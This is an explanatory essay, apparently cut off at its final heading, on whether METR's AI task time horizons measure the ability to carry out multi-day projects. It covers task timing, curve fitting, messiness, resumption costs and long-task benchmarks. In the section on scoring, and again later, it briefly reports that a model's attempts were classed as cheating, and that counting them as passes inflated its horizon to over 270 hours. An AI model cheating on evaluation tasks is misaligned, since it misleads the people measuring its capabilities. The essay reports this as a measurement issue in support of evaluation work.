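# Whether AI task time horizons measure the ability to carry out multi-day projects

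## How a time horizon is measured

A time horizon expresses what an AI system can do as a length of human working time. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous capabilities, made the measure standard. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used it to compare models from 2019 to 2025 on one scale, and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months. Ordinary benchmarks cannot track progress over so long a period, because models fail nearly everything on a new test and pass nearly everything a few years later.

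Time horizons are measured in working time. Whether a horizon of 40 hours means an AI can do a week's work depends on what METR times, whom it times, and how it calculates a single number from those times.

### Tasks and agents

METR tests AI agents, each made up of a language model and a scaffold. The language model is a program that generates text in response to text, and the scaffold is the software that gives the model tools and carries out its commands. In the simplest scaffold that Kwa and colleagues used, the model writes a command, and the scaffold runs it on a computer and returns the output. This repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its allowance of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. David Rein, a METR researcher, put the allowance at about 8 million tokens per attempt in a 2026 interview (AXRP, episode 47), which his host estimated to be roughly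 six Bibles of text. A model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, called its context window, so the scaffold also uses some simple methods to keep long attempts within that limit.

METR estimates a horizon on a fixed collection of tasks, called the task suite. METR's task standard defines a task as a computer environment, written instructions and optional scoring code, which every task in the suite has. The 2025 suite held 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps of 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Ninety-seven came from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), a collection of problems in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that range from a minute to 30 hours. The other seven came from the benchmark RE-Bench and are machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. One nine-minute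 task requires fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task requires writing a script that converts data from one format to another, using rules inferred from examples. One of the eight-hour tasks requires writing custom graphics-processor code so that a program for testing trading strategies runs 30 times faster.

METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes tasks as coherent, self-contained units of work that nobody could trivially split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour maths problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could take one each. Searching ten million words for a buried detail can be divided up in the same way. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows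 what has already failed. This rule gives some support to reading horizons as evidence about projects, because adding more of the same work doesn't make a task longer, and a long task requires some continuity of thought.

### Timing people

Each task needs a human task time, the working time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR gets most of these times from baselines, which are timed attempts by people. For HCAST and RE-Bench, it hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years of experience on average and worked in the same computer environment as the agents. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and on HCAST it paid bonuses for success and for finishing faster than other baseliners. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 baselines totaling 2,529 hours, including those that METR's own staff did for the one-step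 tasks.

The human task time is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which keeps one very slow worker from dominating the figure. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half.

METR leaves out failed attempts, although only 286 of the 558 baselines on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded. Rein argues that a failure is much less informative than a success, because the contractor may never have used the one tool that mattered, may have got bored, or may have dropped a hard task for one with a better chance of a bonus. That is reasonable, but Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that counting only the people who finish makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. They also computed a time horizon for the baseliners, using the same method as for the models, and got about an hour and a half.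 They consider that figure artificially low for the same reasons they discarded the failures.

METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes this as in effect mostly an eight-hour cut-off. It points out that if only attempts under eight hours can finish, a task that takes 1 to 10 hours depending on the person and one that takes 1 to 100 hours will end up with about the same baseline time. For RE-Bench, METR instead gave people a fixed eight hours and told them to score as high as they could. It rated every task at eight hours and set the pass mark for agents at the average score of people who had spent seven to nine hours.

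In the appendix on timing, Kwa and colleagues give no rule on whether baseliners had to finish in one sitting or whether breaks stopped the clock. They mention interruptions there once, as a possible reason why some people gave up, and METR discards those people's attempts. A baseline represents at most about a working day of labour, which the baseliner may have spread over several days. The resulting times therefore can't be used to measure how much longer work takes when someone puts it down and picks it up again later.

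It also follows that task lengths above eight hours are mostly estimates. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, it had measured human times for five of the 31 rated at eight hours or more. *Think Fast* (2026), a later paper that reuses the public part of HCAST, reports that where no baseline succeeded, the published time is a forecast by the task's creator. Kwa and colleagues also mention using trial runs from quality checks and the lengths of similar tasks. The contributor quoted above distrusts these numbers. METR's data rated the easy version of that person's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. The main input was the hours reported by a playtester, and both the playtester and the contributor earned more if the number was higher. Yet the same contributor reran the analysis without the estimated tasks and found the trend almost unchanged. The contributor tentatively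 suggests that the models of early 2025 failed most of those tasks anyway, so errors in their length hardly mattered. If so, the errors will matter more as models start to pass them.

In an analysis of its own modelling choices, METR (2026) estimated that about 80% of single baselines fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of estimates within a factor of four. METR also says the longest ratings are probably too long, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. This error works in the opposite direction to the bias from counting only successes, and it isn't clear which effect is larger.

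Task lengths are based on the times of baseliners who were new to each task. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain that code. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. A "two-hour task" therefore takes a capable newcomer two hours, and someone who knew the project might need only a small part of that.

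### From times to a curve

Agents attempt each task several times, eight in the 2025 paper and six in METR's current procedure, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. The definition of a pass can greatly change the estimate. In June 2026, one model's estimated horizon rose from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours when METR counted as successes the attempts it had classed as cheating, according to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

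METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here relates the probability of success to the logarithm of human task time. With the logarithm, the step from one hour to two counts the same as the step from ten to twenty. The curve is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b · log2(h/t)))

where p is the predicted probability of success, t is the human task time, and h and b are two numbers fitted separately for each agent. When t equals h the logarithm is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope b governs how fast success falls off: each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by exp(−b). METR writes the curve with natural logarithms, which changes only the scale of the slope. The fitting procedure picks the h and b that make the observed passes and fails most probable, and gives less weight to each task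 in a large family of similar ones.

GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, can serve as an example. Newer models have long since overtaken it, and it appears here only for the arithmetic. METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes, and its 80% horizon at 26 minutes. At p = 0.8 the exponential term must equal 1/4, so

b = ln 4 / log2(137/26) ≈ 1.386 / 2.40 ≈ 0.58

and each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success to about 56% of what they were. Eight hours is 480 minutes, or 1.81 doublings beyond the horizon, and the curve gives about 26% there. Forty hours is 4.13 doublings beyond it, which gives about 8%. tdko (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed the 80% horizon as 25 minutes when the result came out. That makes b about 0.565 and moves the 40-hour figure to 9%, with the eight-hour figure still at 26%.

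A percentage point is small compared with the other uncertainties. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5's 50% horizon ran from 68 to 281 minutes, and the larger suite later moved the central estimate to 214 minutes. The suite contains no task longer than 30 hours, so the 40-hour figure comes from extending the curve past the last data point. The shape of the curve at the long end also depends partly on results on short tasks. METR refitted the curve for a 2026 model, Claude Opus 4.6, as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this change improved the model's record, its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, because a few odd failures on trivial tasks had been making the whole curve shallower.

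An agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks at its 50% horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the uncertainty about whether an agent will succeed therefore comes from which task it gets, and retrying would help with only some of the failures.

### Horizon and running time

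A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours, though readers often think it means that an agent can work alone for that long. Agents that succeed are typically several times faster than humans, according to METR, partly because they take fewer actions and can often write in one go what a person would write in several passes. One of the 2025 paper's main authors, writing for METR, describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate.

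A model can also run for far longer than its time horizon. METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1 hour 53 minutes. In a comment on tdko's post, Cole Wyeth compared this with Anthropic's claim of 30 hours of continuous software engineering, and pointed out that anyone can keep a model "working" for 30 hours by slowing it down. An agent that takes 20 minutes to do what would take a person an afternoon has a longer horizon than one that spends two days on a task a person could finish in an hour.

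### From tasks to projects

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to a horizon of one month, which they defined as 167 hours, roughly what a person works in a month. They made the forecast conditional on their results carrying over to real software work. The METR author who corrected the misreading about running time has since asked whether an AI with a three-year horizon would replace someone on a three-year project who gets the usual feedback from a manager, or someone who works entirely alone. The author thinks the question has no right answer, because the suite contains no tasks with repeated exchanges between the agent and a person.

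The same problem arises with projects much shorter than three years. A project that takes 40 hours of work may fill one week, or it may stretch over two months while the worker waits for other people and does other things. Anyone who uses a time horizon to forecast an agent's success on such a project is inferring that the agent will succeed about as often as it does on self-contained tasks that take a person the same number of working hours, however those hours are spread over the calendar.

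## What distinguishes a project from a long task

People call work "multi-day" for quite different reasons. It may contain many hours of labour, or the worker may have to wait for someone else, or one person may hand it to another halfway through. A human task time records only the labour. To see what that leaves out, it helps to separate seven properties of projects:

- Working time is the number of hours of labour that go into the project.
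- Calendar time is the time from its start to its end, including nights, weekends and delays.
- The number of sessions is the number of continuous stretches of work, in each of which the worker keeps an immediate memory of what they are doing.
- The number of people covers everyone who does part of the work, and everyone whose answer or approval it depends on.
- A waiting period is a stretch in which the project can't advance until something outside the worker happens, such as a delivery or a reply.
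- Feedback is late when the worker learns that a step was wrong only after moving on or building further work on it.
- Requirements change when what counts as finished at the end differs from what counted at the start.

These properties often occur together, but they are distinct. Someone who stops work at six and resumes at nine the next morning starts a new session without waiting for anything outside the work. Someone who waits five days for a parcel gets no feedback on their work from it. An engineer who builds on a database design for three weeks before learning that it can't handle the load gets late feedback but is busy the whole time. A handoff always starts a new session for the person who takes over, but most new sessions don't involve a handoff.

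The journalist Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that workplace tasks often connect to other tasks, and that people may disagree about whether a finished task was done well. He expects these complications to matter more as AI models take on tasks that last weeks or months.

### Four cases

Four hypothetical jobs take up time in different ways. In the bug hunt, an engineer spends 40 hours tracking down a fault in one software environment. The reviewed change, an addition to a shared program, also takes 40 hours, but these are spread over three months because several reviewers comment on each version. The training run is a machine-learning experiment that needs ten minutes of attention and five days of waiting. In the shift job, three people work consecutive eight-hour shifts to restore a failed computer system.

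| | Bug hunt | Reviewed change | Training run | Shift job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 40 hours | 40 hours | 10 minutes | 24 hours |
| Calendar time | about a week | three months | five days | one day |
| Sessions | five or more | dozens | two or more | three |
| People | one | one, plus reviewers | one | three |
| Waiting | none | weeks at a time | nearly all of it | none |
| Late feedback | little | yes | yes | possible |
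| Changing requirements | no | likely | no | no |

The bug hunt and the reviewed change have the longest human task time, at 40 hours each, followed by the shift job and then the training run. GPT-5's curve from the previous section gives a success rate of 8% on each of the 40-hour jobs, 12% on the shift job and 90% on the training run.

The tie leaves out most of what makes the reviewed change hard. In the bug hunt, the engineer can run the program after every attempt and see immediately whether it helped. In the reviewed change, the engineer has to remember in the third month why they rejected an alternative in the first month, and by then a reviewer may have asked for something else. A worker could easily be good at one of these jobs and poor at the other.

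The training run takes ten minutes of labour, but a worker who does well on ordinary ten-minute tasks could still fail by not coming back when the run ends, or by forgetting what the run was supposed to test. The ten-minute figure also leaves out the wait. Counting the wait, the same job takes 120 hours, which moves it from the shortest of the four to the longest and cuts the predicted success rate from 90% to under 4%.

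The shift job has no human task time in METR's sense, because METR times one person doing the whole task. The 24 hours are the total across all the shifts, including the time each new person spends reading notes and repeating checks. One person might need only 20 hours of labour, but nobody can work 20 hours at a stretch on a system that has to be running again by the next day.

The bug hunt is by far the closest of the four to what METR measures. Iterative debugging is METR's example of a typical long task, so extending a time horizon to the bug hunt mainly requires assuming that the curve holds for longer tasks. Extending it to the other three also requires assuming that the remaining properties make no difference.

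### What METR's tasks leave out

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that each of their tasks is a self-contained piece of work that someone can reliably finish within a time limit. Such tasks usually require much less background knowledge than the average task in the middle of a larger project.

They list five more differences from real work. A program scores every task, which restricts the form of the answer and reduces the need for judgement. No task involves other autonomous agents, whether colleagues or rivals. Few tasks require careful use of a scarce resource. Few can be lost through a single mistake, as a chess game can, partly because such tasks would make human baselines more expensive. The environment usually changes only when the agent acts on it.

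Of the seven project properties, this list clearly covers only the involvement of others. METR has since made the same point, noting that all its tasks are self-contained, while most tasks that take humans months require collaboration. The remark about punishing mistakes is somewhat relevant to late feedback, since an error does more damage once other work depends on it. A static environment also limits how much requirements can change. But the list doesn't mention calendar time, repeated sessions or waiting.

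### Messiness

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much such differences matter. Two contractors and a researcher checked each HCAST and RE-Bench task for 16 "messiness" factors and gave it one point for each factor present.

Four of the factors make errors more damaging: a scarce resource, a situation that is hard to reset, a good chance of making an irreversible mistake, and an opponent who exploits weak play. Another four make it harder to know what a good result is: the scoring may not be fully automatic, the task may not state all the criteria, the result may have to serve an implied purpose as well as the literal instructions, and the agent may have no easy way to check its answer. Six describe the situation: the task comes from real life, the task is novel, the environment changes by itself, it is hard to tell what caused an effect, the agent has to seek out information, and the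 agent has to coordinate things in real time. The last two are that the agent has to modify its own tools or code, and that it has to improve its own general abilities.

The tasks' average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues rated writing a good research paper between 9 and 15. On HCAST tasks, each additional point of messiness went with a drop of about 8 percentage points in success rate, relative to what the task's length predicted. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in success that length did not.

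However, agents improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks under an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both groups, and Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks. If time horizons keep growing exponentially, a constant handicap on messy tasks would delay agents by a fixed amount of time, whereas slower progress on those tasks would make the delay grow.

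Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's headline should have been that no model in the original study passed more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which he considers the more realistic half. This is a fair warning about what the models of early 2025 could do. But messier tasks also tend to be longer, so the low success rate reflects both messiness and length. Success rates on the messier tasks under an hour rose by 40 points, so the best models passed at least 40% of those, and length probably explains part of the low overall figure.

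The range of the scores is a bigger problem for anyone interested in projects. If the straight-line relationship extended to a score of 12, the success rate on a task with that score would be about 70 percentage points lower than on an average task of the same length. An agent with a 50% chance on the average task would end up below zero, so the line can't hold that far. Also, none of the factors covers stopping and resuming work, handing it over, waiting for days or adapting to new instructions. The definition of real-time coordination even excludes monitoring a training run, unless the task requires several runs in parallel.

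The ratings are also subjective. David Rein of METR told Filan (2026), in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that one of his colleagues would call none of the tasks messy, since they all come with instructions and scoring programs, while much of the difficulty in real work is finding out what to do. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that they picked factors that seemed likely to trouble the models of the time, which probably exaggerates the measured effect and makes it a poorer guide to later models.

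Changes that make a task messier for people can help an agent. In one experiment, Kwa and colleagues took a task that requires finding a fact in a collection of documents, gave the files and folders meaningless names, and removed the name of the relevant report from the question. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's model o1 rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the document used a slightly different name, and then guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely. This is only one task, but it is a reason not to assume that interruptions or handoffs hurt agents' work as much as people's.

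### Accumulated knowledge

People who work on a project know a lot that no task description contains, which Kwa and colleagues call context. A maintainer (someone who looks after a program over time) may remember similar bugs and know where in the code to look and whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. METR's baseliners start without any of this context, so METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do eight hours of an experienced professional's normal work.

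The comparison on METR's own code, in which contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, gives some idea of how much context matters. It covered five recent issues (bugs or requested changes), and maintainers graded the results by hand, from 0 for work that needed a fundamental rewrite to 1 for work they would accept as it stood. Contractor times exist for four pieces of work:

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time | Contractor's grade |
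|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min | 1 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 6 | 93 min | 0.25 |
| 9-2 | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min | 1 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 min | 0.75 |

If the ratios held at every task length, a 40-hour time horizon would correspond to two to eight hours of a maintainer's work, or one working day at most.

The extra time newcomers take varies much less than the ratio does, from about an hour to an hour and a half, so they may instead need a roughly fixed amount of time to learn their way around the codebase. If so, the ratios are large only because the fixes are tiny. A job that takes a newcomer 40 hours would take a maintainer more than 38, and the conversion would hardly matter for work of that length.

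METR found similar evidence using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source programs. The benchmark includes estimates of how long each problem would take an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. On four problems estimated at under 15 minutes, METR's baseliners took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. On two problems estimated at one to four hours, they took between two and three hours.

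Still, this is a handful of cases, and none is close to 40 hours long. One part of the repository work took a maintainer almost four hours and would have helped to separate the two readings, but METR has no contractor time to compare it with. A large project also takes more learning than a small one. Kwa and colleagues note that junior software engineers often need weeks at a company before they contribute anything of economic value. The time needed to learn a project therefore probably grows with its size, though more slowly than the work itself. That would put the right conversion for a 40-hour horizon somewhere between one day and a full week of an experienced person's time, a range the present data can't narrow.

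The conversion also changes as a project goes on. On the first day, a new employee is about as slow as one of METR's baseliners. Two weeks later, the same person works more like a maintainer and finishes many of the remaining pieces faster than a newcomer would. An agent can keep up only if it also learns the project and retains that knowledge between sessions.

The contractors lost time on unfamiliar tools and techniques, while the models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the code. Issue 11 required simple comments in ten files, and the models failed it in all of about 30 attempts. Those models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, are long out of date, so current models may not fail in the same way. But a contractor's time still includes time spent looking up things that a model already knows. Even on tasks that METR designed to require little context, the baseliners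 in a sample of 50 recordings spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information.

### What it costs people to resume work

Experienced staff also have to recover some of their knowledge after a break. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber analysed about 10,000 sessions from 85 programmers, recorded in the mid-2000s. They counted a new session after any break of at least 15 minutes in a programmer's use of the editing software, and measured how long the programmer took after returning to make the first change to the code. This took under a minute in only 10% of the sessions that contained any editing, and over half an hour in about 30%.

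When resuming work, most of the programmers had to look at other parts of the code before changing anything. In the data that tracked movement within files, they made a change without doing so in just 7.5% of sessions. In 17% of sessions, they continued with the last piece of code they had edited. Restarting was easier in those sessions, and in 35% of them the programmers were editing again within a minute.

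These lags overstate how long it takes to resume work. Programmers also read and think before typing when they start something new, and the recordings don't separate that from picking up old work, so Parnin and Rugaber treat their figures as an upper bound. Earlier studies they cite used other methods and also found that interruptions disrupt work substantially. In one, developers typically needed 15 minutes to recover from an interruption. In another, which wasn't limited to programmers, resumed tasks took twice as long, and in a third, people never went back to 40% of their interrupted tasks.

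Parnin, in *Programmer Interrupted*, reports that a programmer takes 10 to 15 minutes to start editing again after an interruption, and is likely to get just one uninterrupted two-hour session a day. DeLine and Parnin (2010) surveyed 371 programmers for *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks* and found that they relied heavily on notes in several media to prepare for these breaks. Some programmers also deliberately leave an error in the code so that the program won't build until they have dealt with the unfinished part.

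At 10 to 15 minutes per restart, 40 hours of work in two-hour sessions includes three to five hours of restarting. If reviews and other duties break the same 40 hours into 60 sessions of 40 minutes, restarting takes 10 to 15 hours, a quarter or more of the total. Over three months, restarting could take even longer, since many of the breaks would last days or weeks and the programmers' breaks started at 15 minutes. The working time of the reviewed change therefore depends partly on how the work is scheduled. Someone who did the same work without interruption might need only 25 to 30 hours, and a fair comparison with an agent has to count restarts for both the person and the agent.

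## Whether the trend extends beyond a working day

Of the four jobs described above, the bug hunt is the easiest case for extending a time horizon, because it differs from METR's tasks mainly in length. A forecast of an agent's success on it, or on similar work that would take a month, depends on three assumptions. Tasks that take people longer must still be harder for agents beyond the range METR has measured. The longer tasks must be of the same kind as the shorter ones, or the curve will not apply to them. And if the forecast is about future models, horizons must keep growing at roughly the recent rate.

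### Where the measurements run out

METR's January 2026 task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or more as the 2025 suite, and the extra tasks made the estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95% interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But for most of the long tasks, the human completion times are still estimated rather than measured, and METR noted at the suite's release that the latest models already failed relatively few of the tasks.

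To put an upper limit on an agent's horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent fails. It had too few of these for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Lee reports that METR's central estimate was 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR commented, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR calculates such intervals by repeatedly resampling its task families, tasks and attempts, with some repeated and others left out, and refitting the curve each time. If a sample leaves out several of the few long tasks that the agent failed, little data constrains the far end of the curve, and the estimate rises sharply.

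Three months later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of roughly 16 hours, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. When METR added the model to its results page on 8 May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. The formula can still produce higher numbers, such as the 270-hour figure that counted cheating as success, which was nine times the length of the longest task in the suite.

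Choices in the analysis also affect estimates more near the upper end of the range of task lengths. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public machine-learning problems. Treating every task rated above eight hours as an eight-hour task lowered recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%.

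METR also tried to correct for errors in the human task times. It added more random error to them, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero error. This gave about 7 hours 40 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%. Most of the alternatives METR tried lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, so the "12-hour" model may have had a horizon of about one working day. However, some models stayed above eight hours even with the cap, so gross overestimates of how long the longest tasks take can't explain those models' results.

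### Whether longer still means harder

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human task time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians, tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's results for 26 models on the 228 tasks. Their method comes from educational testing, where statisticians estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In simplified form, their model is

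log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log2 t)

where p is the probability that an agent succeeds on a task of human time t, α is the agent's ability, β is a slope common to all agents, and f converts human time into difficulty. METR's assumption makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and required only that it never fall.

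The curve they found is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A 30-minute task is barely harder for an AI than a 2-minute one, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. To check that the extra flexibility helped, they fitted the model on four-fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest. Their central estimates were better than those of the straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy.

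This supports using human time as a measure of difficulty for tasks between half an hour and about a day. The support is weaker for the longest tasks, because most of their human times are estimates. An expert estimating how long a task takes may partly be judging how hard it looks, which could make time and difficulty seem more closely related than they are.

Nguyen and Fithian see no a priori reason to expect the line relating task difficulty to human time to stay straight for tasks longer than 30 hours. If the line flattened between 40 and 160 hours, a modest improvement in ability could raise an agent's horizon from one week to one month. If it steepened, the horizon could stay near a week for a long time while the agent's ability kept rising. A straight-line fit would hide either bend, but plotting each task's estimated difficulty against its human time would reveal it, given enough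 long tasks.

Human time is also a poor predictor of models' success in some other kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study that found this for questions about videos, and later research by others that found it across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, writes in a note for METR that OpenAI found no correlation between the price of freelance programming jobs and models' success on them. Price should roughly reflect an engineer's hours, and Kwa says he doesn't know why it didn't predict success.

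Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than their rate of growth. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to allow for failed attempts, small numbers of baselines and guessed times. Accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times moved them by a factor of 2.3 up or down. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon is also twice as long, and the rate of growth stays the same.

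An error that grows with task length would change the estimated rate of progress. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR's hardest tasks attracted its strongest baseliners. If they did, those tasks would look shorter than they are. Kwa says a colleague, Tom Cunningham, has a similar concern: errors in the long tasks, most of which are unmeasured, could have led METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

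METR measured a horizon of about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, and 16 hours is four doublings beyond that. If tasks rated at 16 hours really take 32, while one-hour tasks are rated correctly, horizons doubled five times in the same period, and the doubling time was about 20% shorter than it seemed. If they really take eight hours, horizons doubled only three times, and the doubling time was about a third longer than it seemed. Over the ten doublings from one minute to 16 hours, the same errors would change the doubling time by only about a tenth.

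### Whether month-long tasks are the same kind of task

A working month of 167 hours is more than five times the length of any task in the January suite. Kwa calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught", partly because nobody has defined exactly which tasks the suite is supposed to represent. METR mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in a year or two, and it needs tasks that a program can score. Two evaluators who followed these principles could choose quite different month-long tasks and get different trends.

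This already happens with shorter tasks. When METR replaced its 2025 suite with the larger one, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR attributes most such changes to the tasks themselves and to random variation between runs. The public problems that raised the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 were mostly eight-hour tasks in which the agent has to improve a measurable result, which that model is especially good at. If the month-long tasks in a new suite were mainly of this type, the model's horizon would be much longer than if they required designing a product for a client.

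Kwa notes that most work that takes people months also requires collaboration. It is therefore unusual for a month-long task to be one that a person can do alone from written instructions and a program can score. An agent could have a 167-hour horizon on such tasks and still fail at most of the work people spend a month on.

METR first tried to get past these limits in its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). The new suite, TH2, has tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier suites, and METR also tested models on more open-ended work. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. METR's update gives a doubling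 time of 3.6 months.

The human times for the much longer tasks are estimates. If they are as uncertain as METR's earlier estimates, which were usually within a factor of four, a task estimated at 160 hours could easily take from 40 to 640 hours. Averaging over many tasks reduces random errors but not a shared tendency to guess too high or too low. At 3.6 months per doubling, a shared error of a factor of four would move the date of a one-month horizon by about seven months.

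Models did worse on work that requires judgement. In one test, they designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who welcomed the more creative tests, wasn't surprised by the results, and said much more work is needed.

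Two tests can't establish how well models judge in general, and neither isolates the effect of length, since scoring one argument, for example, needn't take long. But the results matter for long projects because a person who works on something for a month has to decide repeatedly which direction to take and whether a result is worth pursuing. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This training is harder to apply to decisions whose quality is ill-defined or becomes clear only much later, so agents could improve at long, checkable tasks much faster than at making these decisions.

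### What day-long runs test

The largest body of results on tasks longer than those in METR's January suite comes from *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark built by ByteDance Seed, a research team at the Chinese company ByteDance. Its 134 tasks cover science, software, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games. The team estimates that a human expert would need an average of 57.2 hours per task, and 320 hours for the longest. In one task, an agent has to use raw detector data to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves.

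ByteDance Seed gave five models three 12-hour attempts at each task. The agents could run their own tests as often as they liked. They could also submit work to a separate program, the judge, which checked it against hidden tests or grading criteria and returned a score or other feedback. Agents therefore had time to try an approach, learn that it was poor and switch to another.

All five models kept improving, though more and more slowly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had an average score of 39.0 out of 100 after two hours, 48.1 after six and 51.3 after twelve. It thus reached three-quarters of its final score in the first sixth of the time, and the last two hours added only 0.4 points. The averages closely follow the curve

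S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid/t)^β)

where S is the best score so far, t is the agent's running time, Smax is the level the curve approaches, tmid is the time at which it reaches half that level, and β sets its steepness. The same form fitted runs of 28 hours on 80 tasks and 72 hours on 18 tasks. It resembles METR's curve, but here the horizontal axis is the time the agent spends, so a 72-hour run is no evidence of a 72-hour time horizon.

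One experiment tested whether agents benefit from working on a task continuously. On 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 either worked for 12 hours straight or made six separate two-hour attempts, each starting from scratch. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points, while the best of the six attempts averaged 36.1. If long runs helped only by giving the agent more chances to get lucky, the averages should have been about equal. The agent was evidently using what it had learned earlier in the run, which a 40-hour bug hunt also requires.

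A larger context window also helped, but its advantage didn't grow over the run. On 42 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher after two hours with a context window of a million tokens than with one of 200,000. After 12 hours the gap was 4.4 points. Agents could also store information in files, which may be why the gap didn't widen.

*EdgeBench* therefore gives good evidence that agents can make progress on some tasks that would take a person more than a week, but it can't confirm that METR's curve holds at that length. Its headline results are average scores out of 100, and a score of 51 doesn't mean the agent completed half the tasks. ByteDance Seed deliberately chose tasks with a ceiling no current agent could reach. An agent could do much of a 57-hour task and still leave out the part that makes the result usable.

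The scoring also makes mistakes matter less than they would in most projects. The curves record the best score so far, so an agent that ruins its work in the eleventh hour keeps its score from the tenth. In the gravitational-wave task, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made 224 submissions in 12 hours. Only 27 of them improved its best score by at least a tenth of a point, but together with the benchmark's automatic checks they raised it from 42.8 to 67.0. The agent could check its work against a hidden answer every few minutes, which a scientist doing a new analysis can't do.

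Some of the professional tasks are more like ordinary projects. They would take a person about three full days, and many involve several rounds of feedback that imitate a client's reviews, but the agent still gets this feedback within the run. *EdgeBench* mainly tests long searches guided by a reliable score, so the results are most relevant to jobs like the bug hunt, where the engineer can run the program and see whether a change helped.

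### How fast horizons are growing

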